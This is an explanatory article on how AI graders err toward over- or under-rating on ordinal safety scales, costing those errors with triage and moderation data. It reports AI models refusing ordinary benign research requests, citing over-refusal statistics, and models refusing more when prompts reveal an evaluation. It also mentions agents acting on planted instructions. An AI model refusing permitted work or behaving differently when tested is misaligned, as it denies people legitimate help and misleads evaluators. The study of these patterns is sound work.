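# Over-rating and under-rating on ordinal safety scales: measuring, costing and correcting the direction of AI graders' errors

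## What an ordinal safety rating is and what the sign of its error means

An ordinal safety rating assigns something one of a few ordered levels, such as safe, low, medium or high, according to how harmful, urgent or dangerous it is. AI models, usually called graders or judges in this role, now do much of this rating. They take in a text, a log of another system's actions, a description of a patient or a set of test results, and return a level. Because the levels are ordered, every wrong rating has a direction, either too severe (over-rating) or too mild (under-rating). Two graders that make the same number of mistakes can do very different amounts of damage if one over-rates and the other under-rates.

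### What gets rated

Microsoft offers customers a filter that rates AI-generated material for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on a four-level severity scale of safe, low, medium and high. A threshold setting determines which levels the filter flags. Microsoft sets the threshold at medium by default for text models that customers deploy from its catalogue.

An AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email and file storage, may do harm without writing any harmful text. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, therefore grades what agents do after an attacker has planted instructions in the material they read. The scale runs from L0 to L6: L0 (no harmful effect), L1 (a control blocked the attempt), L2 (a reversible action that affects only the user), L3 (an irreversible action that affects only the user), L4 (an action that affects someone else), L5 (an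 action that grants access or privileges) and L6 (a chain of harmful actions, each worse than the last).

Urgency is a third kind of severity. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 written cases and asked how soon the person needed care: routine follow-up, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate care.

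Developers also rate whole models by their capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level in a dangerous domain until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind (2025) has a comparable scale, to which it added the Tracked Capability Level in April 2026. People decide these levels using test results and expert opinion, but the boundaries work the same way. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. This was already a decision about direction, because it resolved doubt toward the more severe level. By 3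 September, when OpenAI released the model, its *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra Critical outright.

### Order without equal spacing

An ordinal scale guarantees only the order of its levels. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's consumer health tool on a scale of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Moving from "weeks" to "24 to 48 hours" shortens the wait by far more than moving from there to the emergency department, but the second move may be the one that keeps the patient alive. On the agent scale, the steps do not measure the same thing, because L2 and L3 differ in whether anyone can undo the action, while L3 and L4 differ in whom it affects.

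*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that numbering the levels and averaging them, a common practice on AI leaderboards, can systematically reverse the effects an analyst estimates, and that collecting more data does not fix the problem. A finer scale does not always carry more information, either. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) argue that a safe/unsafe label is too coarse for safety work, but also note that some raters use only the ends of a scale and others bunch their scores around a few favourites.

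A level matters in practice because of the action it leads to. Microsoft's default setting filters text rated medium or high. If a grader rates a text one level too high, the error changes the outcome when the text belongs at low, but not when it belongs at medium, because that text would have been filtered anyway. So it helps to distinguish the level boundary, where a grader passes from one level to the next, from the cut-off, the rating at which a person or system acts.

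### Underlying severity, noise and boundaries

Severity itself varies by degrees, and the levels are bands cut out of it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a standard model of this from educational testing. They apply it to AI judges of quality, but the algebra works just as well for harm or urgency. Each case has an underlying severity $\theta$ that nobody can observe directly. The grader's internal reading of the case is that severity plus noise:

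$$Z = \theta + \varepsilon$$

A series of increasing boundaries $\beta_k$ divides the line into bands, and the grader outputs level $k$ when $Z$ lands between $\beta_k$ and $\beta_{k+1}$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve very close to the normal one), the chance of a rating at level $k$ or above is

$$P(\text{level} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

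Here $\alpha$ is the grader's discrimination. A larger $\alpha$ means less noise, so the grader more reliably puts cases in the right order.

The formula's result depends on the gap $\theta - \beta_k$. When the gap is wide, only unusually large noise moves a case across the boundary, but a little noise is enough when the gap is narrow. Suppose that the correct boundary between "no review" and "review" is 1.0, that $\alpha$ is 4, and that there are 100 cases at each of four severities. The third column below gives the expected errors of a grader whose boundary is correct, and the fourth gives those of a grader with the same discrimination whose boundary has dropped to 0.6.

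| Underlying severity | Correct rating | Errors with boundary at 1.0 | Errors with boundary at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no review | 2 too high | 8 too high |
| 0.9 | no review | 40 too high | 77 too high |
| 1.1 | review | 40 too low | 12 too low |
| 2 | review | 2 too low | 0 too low |
| All 400 cases | | 42 too high, 42 too low | 85 too high, 12 too low |

With the boundary in the right place, nearly all the errors fall on the cases at 0.9 and 1.1, and they split evenly. Moving the boundary lowers accuracy only from 79% to 76%, but there are now seven errors in one direction for every one in the other. A grader can therefore rank cases well and still make errors mostly in one direction.

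The noise in the model can include mistakes that a grader repeats on every run. When Weilnhammer and colleagues put the same messages to the chatbots three times, the answers hardly changed (an intraclass correlation of 0.971, where 1 is perfect repetition). If a grader misreads a case the same way each time, asking again and taking a majority vote may achieve little. Ratings alone also can't show whether a grader reads every case as 0.4 more severe or sets every boundary 0.4 lower, because the formula uses only the difference between severity and boundary.

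The triage data largely fit this account. Of the chatbots' wrong answers, 94.9% were one level off, whereas a rater that chose wrong levels at random would be one level off about half the time. The chatbots under-rated 23 emergencies, all by a single level, as "within 24 to 48 hours". Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the same point experimentally. They separated clear cases, with one right answer, from edge cases, where physicians considered two neighbouring levels reasonable, and then added remarks from family or friends who played down the symptoms. With these remarks, the share of shifted ratings rose from 3.3% to 13.3% in edge cases but did not change significantly in clear cases. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, so this is better evidence that ratings near a boundary are easily changed than that the remarks consistently lowered them.

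There is also good evidence for displaced boundaries. In the triage study, 763 of 786 errors were upward. When Weilnhammer and colleagues investigated the cause, they found that the chatbots put the cases in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the boundaries between ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, report a similar pattern for hate speech. Nine AI models all flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, but a scale built from the models' ratings alone ordered the comments almost as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.916).

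In the same hate-speech study, no single shift describes the models, because on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide they were generally less likely to give a high rating than their overall tendency implied. The fitted boundaries between ratings were also out of order on those three questions. A model of consecutive bands therefore poorly describes how the grader uses the scale there, however closely the graders agree with one another.

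### Signed error, absolute error and accuracy

To measure any of this, someone has to supply a reference label, the level that counts as correct for each case. It may be wrong itself, since true severity is out of reach. Given one, number the levels in order and subtract:

- **Signed error** is the grader's level minus the reference level. A positive value means over-rating and a negative one under-rating.
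- **Absolute error** is the same difference without its sign: how many levels off, in either direction.
- **Exact accuracy** is the share of cases where the difference is zero.

A chatbot that answers "immediately" (4) for a case that belongs at "within a week" (2) has a signed error of +2 and an absolute error of 2. The mean signed error in the triage study was +0.47 levels.

Owiredu-Ashley reports all three measures for a panel of AI judges. The reference was a rule-based program that read the logs of 188 agent episodes.

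| Judge | Exact accuracy | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 0.27 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.35 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 0.08 | +0.01 |

Together, the last two columns show how much of a model's error is over-rating and how much is under-rating. Mean absolute error is the average over-rating plus the average under-rating, and mean signed error is the average over-rating minus the average under-rating, so half their sum is the average over-rating. Claude Opus 4.8 over-rates by about 0.325 of a level on average and under-rates by 0.025, so its errors are almost entirely upward. Gemini 3.5 Flash over-rates by 0.045 and under-rates by 0.035, which is close to balanced.

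An average can still hide an error that matters. All three judges rated every L6 chain as L4, two levels too mild, but the test runs produced only three such chains, so the averages stayed positive. The ChatGPT Health results show the same problem on a larger scale. Among clear cases, the tool rated 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases too high and 33 of 64 responses to emergencies too low. The emergencies came from just two clinical scenarios, and one of them, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 low ratings. When these errors are pooled, the needless doctor's visits offset the missed emergencies. This pull toward the middle of the scale is called range compression. It can produce a directional error at one level that disappears from the average over the whole scale, so careful measurement is done level by level.

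The sign of a single error depends only on the order of the levels, so unequal spacing doesn't affect it. But a mean of signed errors gives every step the same weight, even when the steps are unequal. If one case is rated a level too high and another a level too low, the errors average to zero. That average hides how serious the second error is if the case is a patient with respiratory failure whom the tool told to wait a day.

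### Two graders

Owiredu-Ashley prefers a safety instrument that over-flags to one that is too permissive. Many people in safety would agree, and Ramaswamy and colleagues explain why in medicine, where under-rating can delay or rule out life-saving treatment, while over-rating mostly means extra use of health services. But how much accuracy is it worth giving up to have over-rating errors rather than under-rating ones?

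Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are serious and need human review. Grader A catches every serious case but over-rates 100 mild ones. Grader B never over-rates a mild case but under-rates 50 of the serious ones. Suppose also that a miss has a weight of 20 and a false alarm a weight of 1, though choosing such weights is a problem in itself.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 0 |
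| Misses | 0 | 50 |
| Exact accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Mean signed error | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Cases sent to review | 200 | 50 |
| Total cost | 100 | 1,000 |

B makes half as many mistakes as A but costs ten times as much. Let the cost ratio $r$ be the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. In units of one false alarm, A costs 100 and B costs $50r$, so B is the better choice only when a miss costs less than two false alarms ($r < 2$).

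Sending all 1,000 cases to review is correct for only 10% of them, but its total cost of 900 units is still lower than B's. Reviewing none of them is correct for 90%, the same as A, and costs 2,000 units.

Profiles like B's do occur. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, but it marked 10.4% of missing points as present and only 0.1% of present points as missing, so a pass mark based on its scores lets through more answers than it should. Although this was not a safety task, an accuracy above 95% would look just as reassuring on a safety task.

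The number of errors matters as well as their direction. If B lowered 4 serious cases instead of 50, its errors would cost 80 units at the same cost ratio, less than A's, even though they would all still be misses. If two graders err only toward mildness and every miss costs the same, the one with fewer errors has the lower total cost, however much a miss costs. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, total cost depends only on the number of errors, so the more accurate grader is better. The sign of a grader's errors therefore matters more than its accuracy only under some conditions.

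## Deciding which direction of error costs more

The example of Graders A and B assumed that a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. On a real scale someone has to work that figure out, and there will usually be several figures, because each level boundary separates a different pair of actions. The work takes five steps:

1. Write down what happens at each level. If two neighbouring levels lead to the same action, confusing them costs nothing.
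2. At each boundary, name who pays for a mistake in each direction: the user, a reviewer, the company or a stranger.
3. Ask whether anyone can undo the mistake afterwards.
4. Estimate the chance that a later check catches it in time.
5. Count how often each level occurs, because a cheap mistake on a common level can add up to more than an expensive one on a rare level.

### A cost table for a four-level scale

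Suppose a chat service rates each request as safe, low, medium or high. It answers safe requests, answers low ones with a warning, and holds medium ones for human review. It refuses high ones and immediately suspends the account. The unit of cost is one needless human review. The figures below are invented, but a real service would have to reason in the same way.

When a grader confuses safe with low, a needless warning irritates people and a missing one rarely matters, so both errors can be given a cost of 0.1. Between low and medium, over-rating wastes one review, at a cost of 1, while under-rating lets a harmful answer out. If that harm has a cost of 25 and a user's complaint prevents it one time in five, the expected cost of under-rating is 0.8 × 25 = 20.

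A request that should be rated high but is rated medium still goes to a reviewer. If the harm would cost 60 and reviewers stop nine cases in ten, the expected cost of this under-rating is 0.1 × 60 = 6. Over-rating a medium request as high costs more, at an assumed 30, because the service suspends someone who should only have waited for a review.

In this example, 9,000 of 10,000 requests are safe, 800 are low, 180 are medium and 20 are high. The grader rates 5% of each level one step too high and 5% one step too low, except that safe requests can't be rated too low and high ones can't be rated too high.

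| Boundary | One over-rating | One under-rating | Cost ratio | All over-ratings | All under-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 450 errors, cost 45 | 40 errors, cost 4 |
| Low / medium | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 errors, cost 40 | 9 errors, cost 180 |
| Medium / high | 30 | 6 | 0.2 | 9 errors, cost 270 | 1 error, cost 6 |
| Total | | | | 355 | 190 |

Over the whole scale, over-rating costs nearly twice as much as under-rating, and nine wrongful suspensions account for most of the cost of over-rating. The cost ratio is 20 at one boundary and 0.2 at the next, so the less costly direction of error differs between them. Someone who looked only at the decision to send a request for review would want a grader that tends to over-rate.

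The service could reduce the cost of over-rating without changing the grader. If a person had to confirm each suspension before it took effect, a wrongly high rating might cost 2 instead of 30. The total cost of over-rating would then fall to 103, and under-rating would become the costlier direction. The service may therefore want to review the actions that ratings trigger before retuning the grader.

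Errors of more than one step need their own cost entries. A high request rated low skips both the reviewer and the suspension, so it costs 0.8 × 60 = 48. Adding the two one-step costs would give only 26.

### The case that under-rating costs more

An under-rated case usually gets no review, so nobody finds out that the rating was wrong. If reviewers see only what the grader flags, their records will contain every false alarm and no misses, and an operator who adjusts the grader in response to complaints will tend to make its ratings milder.

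The harm may also be irreversible by the time anyone notices it. According to the OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), more than 300 paid advertisements containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material got past Meta's automated review and reached over 29,000 users. Taking the advertisements down can't undo that exposure. Mistakenly holding back an innocent advertisement would have delayed the advertiser.

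A later check makes under-rating less harmful only if the check works. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the account went to human reviewers. OpenAI told a Canadian minister that it banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had found no credible and imminent planning. The attack, on 10 February 2026, killed eight people and injured at least 25, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring users to the police, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. According to The Next Web (2026), the company says it would now refer the same account.

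The automated system worked as intended in this case. If there was a mistake, it came at the next boundary, between banning a user and calling the police. The number of deaths shows how much harm a miss at that boundary can do, but the cost ratio also depends on how many harmless people a lower threshold exposes to a police inquiry and how often a referral prevents an attack.

### The case that over-rating costs more

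False alarms take time from the people who have to find the real cases. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026) reports that investigators have complained in court that Meta's automated tools flood them with "junk" tips, which they often can't use to build a case. Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators* adds that the unusable reports divert resources from genuine cases. This testimony describes workload and doesn't count the children whom investigators reached too late. It does show why the second step of the procedure matters, because Meta sends the tips but the police read them, and a cost table drawn up from Meta's side alone would leave out most of the cost of over-rating.

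Some arithmetic shows how false alarms turn into misses. Grader A flagged 100 serious cases and 100 mild ones. If reviewers have time for only 100 of the 200 and read them in random order, they will reach about 50 serious cases. Grader B, which missed half the serious cases outright, does just as well. In general, with $S$ serious and $F$ mild cases in the queue and time to read $C$ of them,

$$\text{serious cases read} = \frac{C\,S}{S+F}$$

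Adding one more mild case to the queue lowers this number by about $CS/(S+F)^2$. Leaving out one serious case lowers it by about $CF/(S+F)^2$. Dividing the second loss by the first gives the cost ratio, $F/S$.

For Grader A's queue that ratio is 1, however harmful a miss is, because either kind of error now leaves a serious case unread. If a surge brings in 300 serious cases alongside the 100 mild ones, the ratio falls to one third, and a false alarm does three times as much harm as a miss. On a quiet day, when reviewers can read everything, the ratio returns to 20.

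When most of the queue is false alarms, the formula gives a high ratio because one more false alarm takes little review time away from serious cases. The total loss is still large: if a queue holds 900 mild cases and 100 serious ones, and reviewers have time to check 100 cases picked at random, they reach only about 10 of the serious ones. Reviewers who can spot urgent cases at a glance will do better, but tired reviewers who have stopped taking alarms seriously may do worse.

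Refusals of harmless requests are easier to count. A refusal isn't a rating, but it shows which side of a boundary a request fell on. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a borderline pathogen, and a "dual-use" one about a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. Across 19 models in May 2026, the refusal rate was 20% for the harmless version, 34% for the borderline one and 42% for the dual-use one. When a model is one step in an automated research pipeline, a refusal stops the whole pipeline.

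The graders behind these averages differ widely. Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of the benign prompts and 95% of the dual-use ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the stricter one improved only on borderline prompts, where refusals rose from 91.5% to 96.2%. With equal numbers of benign and borderline requests, the change is worthwhile only if refusing one more borderline prompt does more good than refusing about nine more benign ones does harm. The cause may be a filter around the model, because 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy reason.

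Which model's errors do less harm depends heavily on how common each kind of request is. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of benign prompts and 82% of dual-use ones, while Opus 4.6 refused 33% and 100%. If the two kinds were equally common, and refusing the dual-use prompts were always right, Opus 4.6's errors would do less total harm whenever a miss was more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a needless refusal. If benign requests outnumbered dual-use ones by a thousand to one, that threshold would be about 1,700. Refusing the dual-use prompts may not be right, however, because they describe plausible research. On a separate set of 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, both models refused every time, so by that standard Opus 4.6's extra refusals had no benefit.

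A test of over-refusal can exaggerate the problem if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often four open models refused benign prompts in six languages. The models refused 4% to 9% of prompts that looked like ordinary use and 8% to 12% of prompts that explicitly announced an evaluation.

Over-rating does less harm when people can appeal and appeals work. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI moderators remove posts they shouldn't, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get such errors corrected. Meta replies that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and find 10% more real violations, and that users can appeal. Both accounts may be true, since an average over all languages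 can improve while some languages get worse. To fill in the cost table, it would help to know what share of wrongful removals Meta reverses, and how quickly.

### Trauma triage as a precedent

Emergency medicine has long had to choose between these two errors. In field triage, ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured person to a specialized trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. The current US guideline, *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), gives targets of at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage.

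The two percentages have different denominators. Under-triage is the share of seriously injured patients whom crews take to a non-trauma hospital. Over-triage is the share of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom crews take to a trauma centre. If 100 of 1,000 patients were seriously injured and a system were exactly on both targets, crews would take 5 of those 100 to a non-trauma hospital and 315 of the other 900 to a trauma centre unnecessarily, a ratio of 1 to 63.

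The gap exists because under-triage can increase mortality, whereas over-triage mainly wastes scarce resources. In one large study, seriously injured adults treated in top-level trauma centres had 20% lower in-hospital mortality and 25% lower one-year mortality than those treated in non-trauma hospitals. Because the two rates move in opposite directions, reducing under-triage means accepting more needless transports.

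The targets do not specify how much worse a miss is than a needless transport, but we can calculate what ratio would justify them. A review of actual practice found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. If a system with 14% under-triage and 31% over-triage moved to the targets, it would miss 9 fewer of the same 1,000 patients and transport 36 more unnecessarily. The move is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless transport. Suppose that 10 in 100 seriously injured patients would die in an ordinary hospital. A 20% reduction in deaths would save 2 of them, so about 50 misses lead to one additional death. On these assumptions, the move is worthwhile if saving a life matters more than avoiding 200 needless transports, and few people would doubt that it does.

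If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were seriously injured, the same change in rates would prevent about one miss and add 40 needless transports. The break-even ratio would rise from 4 to 44. The ambulance targets therefore cannot simply be reused for an AI grader that finds one dangerous request in every hundred thousand.

Some misses do more harm than others. An article from the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma describes a centre with 16% under-triage when deciding whether to call out its trauma team. Only 14% of the under-triaged patients were at high risk, meaning they needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding, or died in hospital. If a miss does 100 units of harm to a high-risk patient and none to anyone else, the average miss does 14 units. Treating every miss as the worst case would overstate the average harm about sevenfold.

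The benefit of a trauma centre is also less certain for older adults, because some studies found lower mortality and others found no difference. Yet non-trauma hospitals treat half of the seriously injured older adults in the US. Doctors therefore know least about the harm from the most common kind of miss. Until there is better evidence, Newgard and colleagues favour sending these patients to trauma centres.

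A second triage at the first hospital could catch some of these patients, but according to the American College of Surgeons, fewer than half of US states have arrangements for one. The College's *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) does require every trauma centre to audit how often it over-triages and under-triages when deciding whether to call out its trauma team.

The guideline covers ordinary emergency calls and excludes mass-casualty events. The queue formula suggests why the same tolerance for over-triage would be dangerous in those events. When most waiting patients are seriously hurt and there are too few surgeons, each mildly injured patient who gets a place probably takes it from someone who needs it.

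### No model is best on both errors

AI models that rate urgency face the same trade-off. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, tested 12 models on 527 clear medical cases with the four-level scale from the ChatGPT Health study. They tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model picked a level. In the second, it answered as it would in a chat, and a separate AI judge worked out which level the answer conveyed. Three of the models show the pattern:

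| Model | Picks a level: exact | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Chat: exact | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

When the models picked levels, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 12, GPT-5-mini over-triaged the least and Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged the least. Which of them is best depends on how bad under-triaging a case is relative to over-triaging one. Per 100 cases, Gemini over-triages 10.5 more than Claude and under-triages 4.6 fewer, so it is better than Claude if under-triage is more than about 2.3 times as bad as over-triage. GPT-5-mini is best only if under-triage is less than a quarter as bad. Claude is best between those points, and none of the other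 nine models is best at any ratio. Choosing between Claude and Gemini therefore only requires knowing whether the ratio is above or below 2.3, and most doctors would surely put it higher for a missed emergency.

These calculations weight every under-rating equally, and they depend on the mix of cases. Half of the 527 cases were emergencies, a far larger share than a public chatbot is likely to receive. With fewer emergencies, there would be fewer chances to miss one and more chances to send a healthy person to hospital, so the break-even would probably be well above 2.3.

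The direction of error also varied along the scale. Models often rated mild cases too urgent, but some also missed many emergencies. Error rates on emergencies ranged from under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B. If a grader makes both errors, moving every boundary down would catch more emergencies but also cause more needless visits.

Every model over-rated less and under-rated more in chat than when it picked levels. Claude's errors were almost evenly balanced when it picked levels, but in chat it under-rated ten times as often as it over-rated. When a model's two answers differed, the chat answer was the less urgent one 91% of the time on average. In emergencies, models often opened with mild advice, such as calling a doctor, and mentioned the emergency department only further down. A company that checked only the levels its model picks would therefore underestimate how often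 it under-rates in chat, and could end up guarding against over-rating instead. The AI judge adds some error, though it agreed with human readers at least as often as they agreed with each other.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, found that the form of the input had a similar effect. They compared models' urgency ratings with nurses' ratings for children in an emergency department. On the raw notes, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, disagreed with the nurses in 59% of cases, rating 6% too mild and 53% too severe. With short summaries of the notes, disagreement fell to 52%, but under-rating rose to 21%. The summaries therefore raise the total cost of errors if an under-rating costs more than about 1.5 times as much as an over-rating. Nurses' ratings vary too, so some of these disagreements may be the nurses' errors.

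### When the direction hardly matters

When over-rating and under-rating cost about the same, accuracy is enough to choose between graders. The range of cost ratios where this holds can be wide. In the AcuityBench figures, Claude Opus 4.7 picked levels most accurately and also had the lowest error cost at every ratio from about 0.23 to 2.3. Labels that only sort an archive, or that trigger a warning people can dismiss, often fall in this range. Outside it, the cut-off should be based on the cost ratio. Rating a whole AI model is a different case, because one wrong rating can affect everyone who uses the model.

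The direction of error also matters little when ratings are used only to rank cases. Suppose a team reads the 50 most severe transcripts each day. If a grader rates every transcript one level too high, the team will still read the same 50, as long as the scale has room at the top. The nine hate-speech models, which ordered comments much as people did, would work well for this purpose. If the scale has no room, medium and high cases both receive the highest rating, and the team can no longer tell which to read first. The ranking also fails if the grader over-rates only some kinds of transcript, such as those with crude language, because they then move ahead of more dangerous ones that are politely worded.

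## Building reference labels that do not create the error themselves

To cost a grader's errors, we first count its over-ratings and under-ratings, and that count depends on the reference labels. If the labelers rated too mildly, a fair grader will look too severe, and an operator who "corrects" it will cause misses.

### How a mild reference makes a fair grader look severe

Let $G$ be the grader's level for a case, $R$ the reference label and $T$ the level the case deserves. Then

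$$G - R = (G - T) - (R - T)$$

The measured signed error is the grader's real signed error minus the reference's signed error. Suppose 100 cases deserve low and 100 deserve medium, and a fair grader gets 10 of each wrong. The labellers mark 30 of the medium cases as low. If the grader is as accurate on those 30 as on the rest, it correctly rates 27 of them medium, and all 27 count as over-ratings.

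| | Against the correct levels | Against the mild reference |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 10 | 37 |
| Too low | 10 | 7 |
| Exact accuracy | 90% | 78% |
| Mean signed error | 0 | +0.15 |

If an operator raised the grader's boundary until the measured error reached zero, the grader would actually under-rate by 0.15 of a level.

Labelling errors distort a grader's measured error rates even when labellers are as likely to rate a request too high as too low. The chat service in the cost table has 180 medium requests and 20 high ones. If labellers mark a tenth of each as the other, the requests labelled high will include 18 that are high and 18 that are medium. A perfect grader would then appear to under-rate half of them. The problem gets worse as the top level gets rarer, so a missed-emergency rate based on a few labels deserves suspicion.

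### Choosing the cases

A random sample of 500 from that service's 10,000 requests would contain about nine medium requests and one high one. For each boundary that triggers an action, the test set therefore needs far more cases from both sides than ordinary traffic supplies.

One way to find doubtful cases is to run several graders over the traffic and pick the cases where they disagree. Picking only cases that the tested grader flagged would hide its misses, so the set also needs a random sample of cases that no grader flagged. A grader's stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases are doubtful. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health gave an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and that even this gap disappeared when they compared answers to the same case. The psychiatric chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-rated.

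Oversampling distorts totals unless the tester records what share of each kind of case they drew. If the set holds 100 of the 9,000 safe requests and all 20 high ones, each over-rated safe request represents 90 in real traffic, while each under-rated high request counts once. With only 20 high requests, a grader that gets all of them right could still be missing up to about 14% of such requests, at the usual 95% confidence.

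### Keeping disagreement as a range

Several people should rate each case without seeing one another's ratings or the grader's. When they split between two neighbouring levels and both sides have good reasons, the tester can accept either level. The signed error is then zero if the grader chose one of those two levels, and otherwise it is the signed distance between the grader's rating and the nearer one.

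Reference labels that accept a range of levels can remove many apparent errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the exact urgency level in 116 of 150 responses. Of the other 34, 17 gave a level that the researchers had listed in advance as acceptable.

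The ChatGPT Health data show how much a single label can hide. In 24 of the 60 written cases, or vignettes, the physicians accepted both "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department". Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the tool chose the less urgent of the two 72.7% of the time. Here is how the same 384 answers would score under three different references:

| Reference label | Too mild | Too severe |
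|---|---|---|
| Emergency department only | 73% | 0% |
| Within 24 to 48 hours only | 0.5% | 27% |
| Either | 0.5% | 0% |

The range is the fairest of the three, but because it spans the boundary that matters most, a tool that never sent any of these patients to an emergency department would also score perfectly. The tester should therefore report how often the grader chose each end of the range, and keep every individual rating so that others can set the range differently.

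### Human raters have their own severity

High agreement between raters does not show that their labels are right. Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that raters can be highly consistent while sharing the same bias, and that the usual agreement statistics do not measure how severe each rater is.

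They recommend the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the severity of the raters together with that of the cases. For a single question, the log-odds that rater $j$ gives case $n$ level $k$ rather than the level below are

$$\ln\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = B_n - C_j - F_k$$

Here $B_n$ is the severity of the case, $F_k$ is the height of the boundary, and $C_j$ is how much more harm this rater needs to see before moving up a level. Exam researchers call $C_j$ "severity" because a harsh examiner withholds high marks, but on a harm scale a rater with a high $C_j$ gives milder ratings. If an average rater is equally likely to call a case low or medium, then between those two levels a rater with $C_j = 1$ picks medium 27% of the time, and one with $C_j = -1$ picks it 73% of the time.

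Niu and colleagues applied the model to 36,400 human safety ratings from DICES, a public dataset of conversations with a chatbot. They found that the raters differed in severity and that there were problems with how the rating scale worked. A label in such a dataset therefore depends partly on who rated the case. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the same family of models to separate the quality of an AI system's output from the raters' habits, including range compression.

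One severity figure per rater may be too simple. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* extends the model to raters who are strict at one boundary and ordinary at the others, and finds that such differences change who passes and who fails. On a safety scale, such a rater might use "medium" as readily as other raters do but rarely use "high".

The correction works only if raters share enough cases to connect them and the model fits. It also compares raters only with one another, so if the whole panel is too mild, the corrected labels will be too.

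Reference labels also depend on the raters' profession. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave the same urgency level as physicians for 53% of the children, while ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76%. If the nurses' ratings were the reference, a grader that matched the physicians perfectly would be marked wrong for 47% of those children.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

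The most public dispute over a directional error has largely been about labels and answer formats. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added readings such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, remarks from family or friends, and obstacles to getting care, which produced 960 responses. The main finding reported in the journal and the press was that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) described this as more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to need emergency care.

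ChatGPT Health under-rated the condition in 33 of 64 responses. The responses come from four vignettes: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without readings. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables, it under-rated the asthma attack in 13 of 16 responses with readings and 15 of 16 without, and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 with readings and none without.

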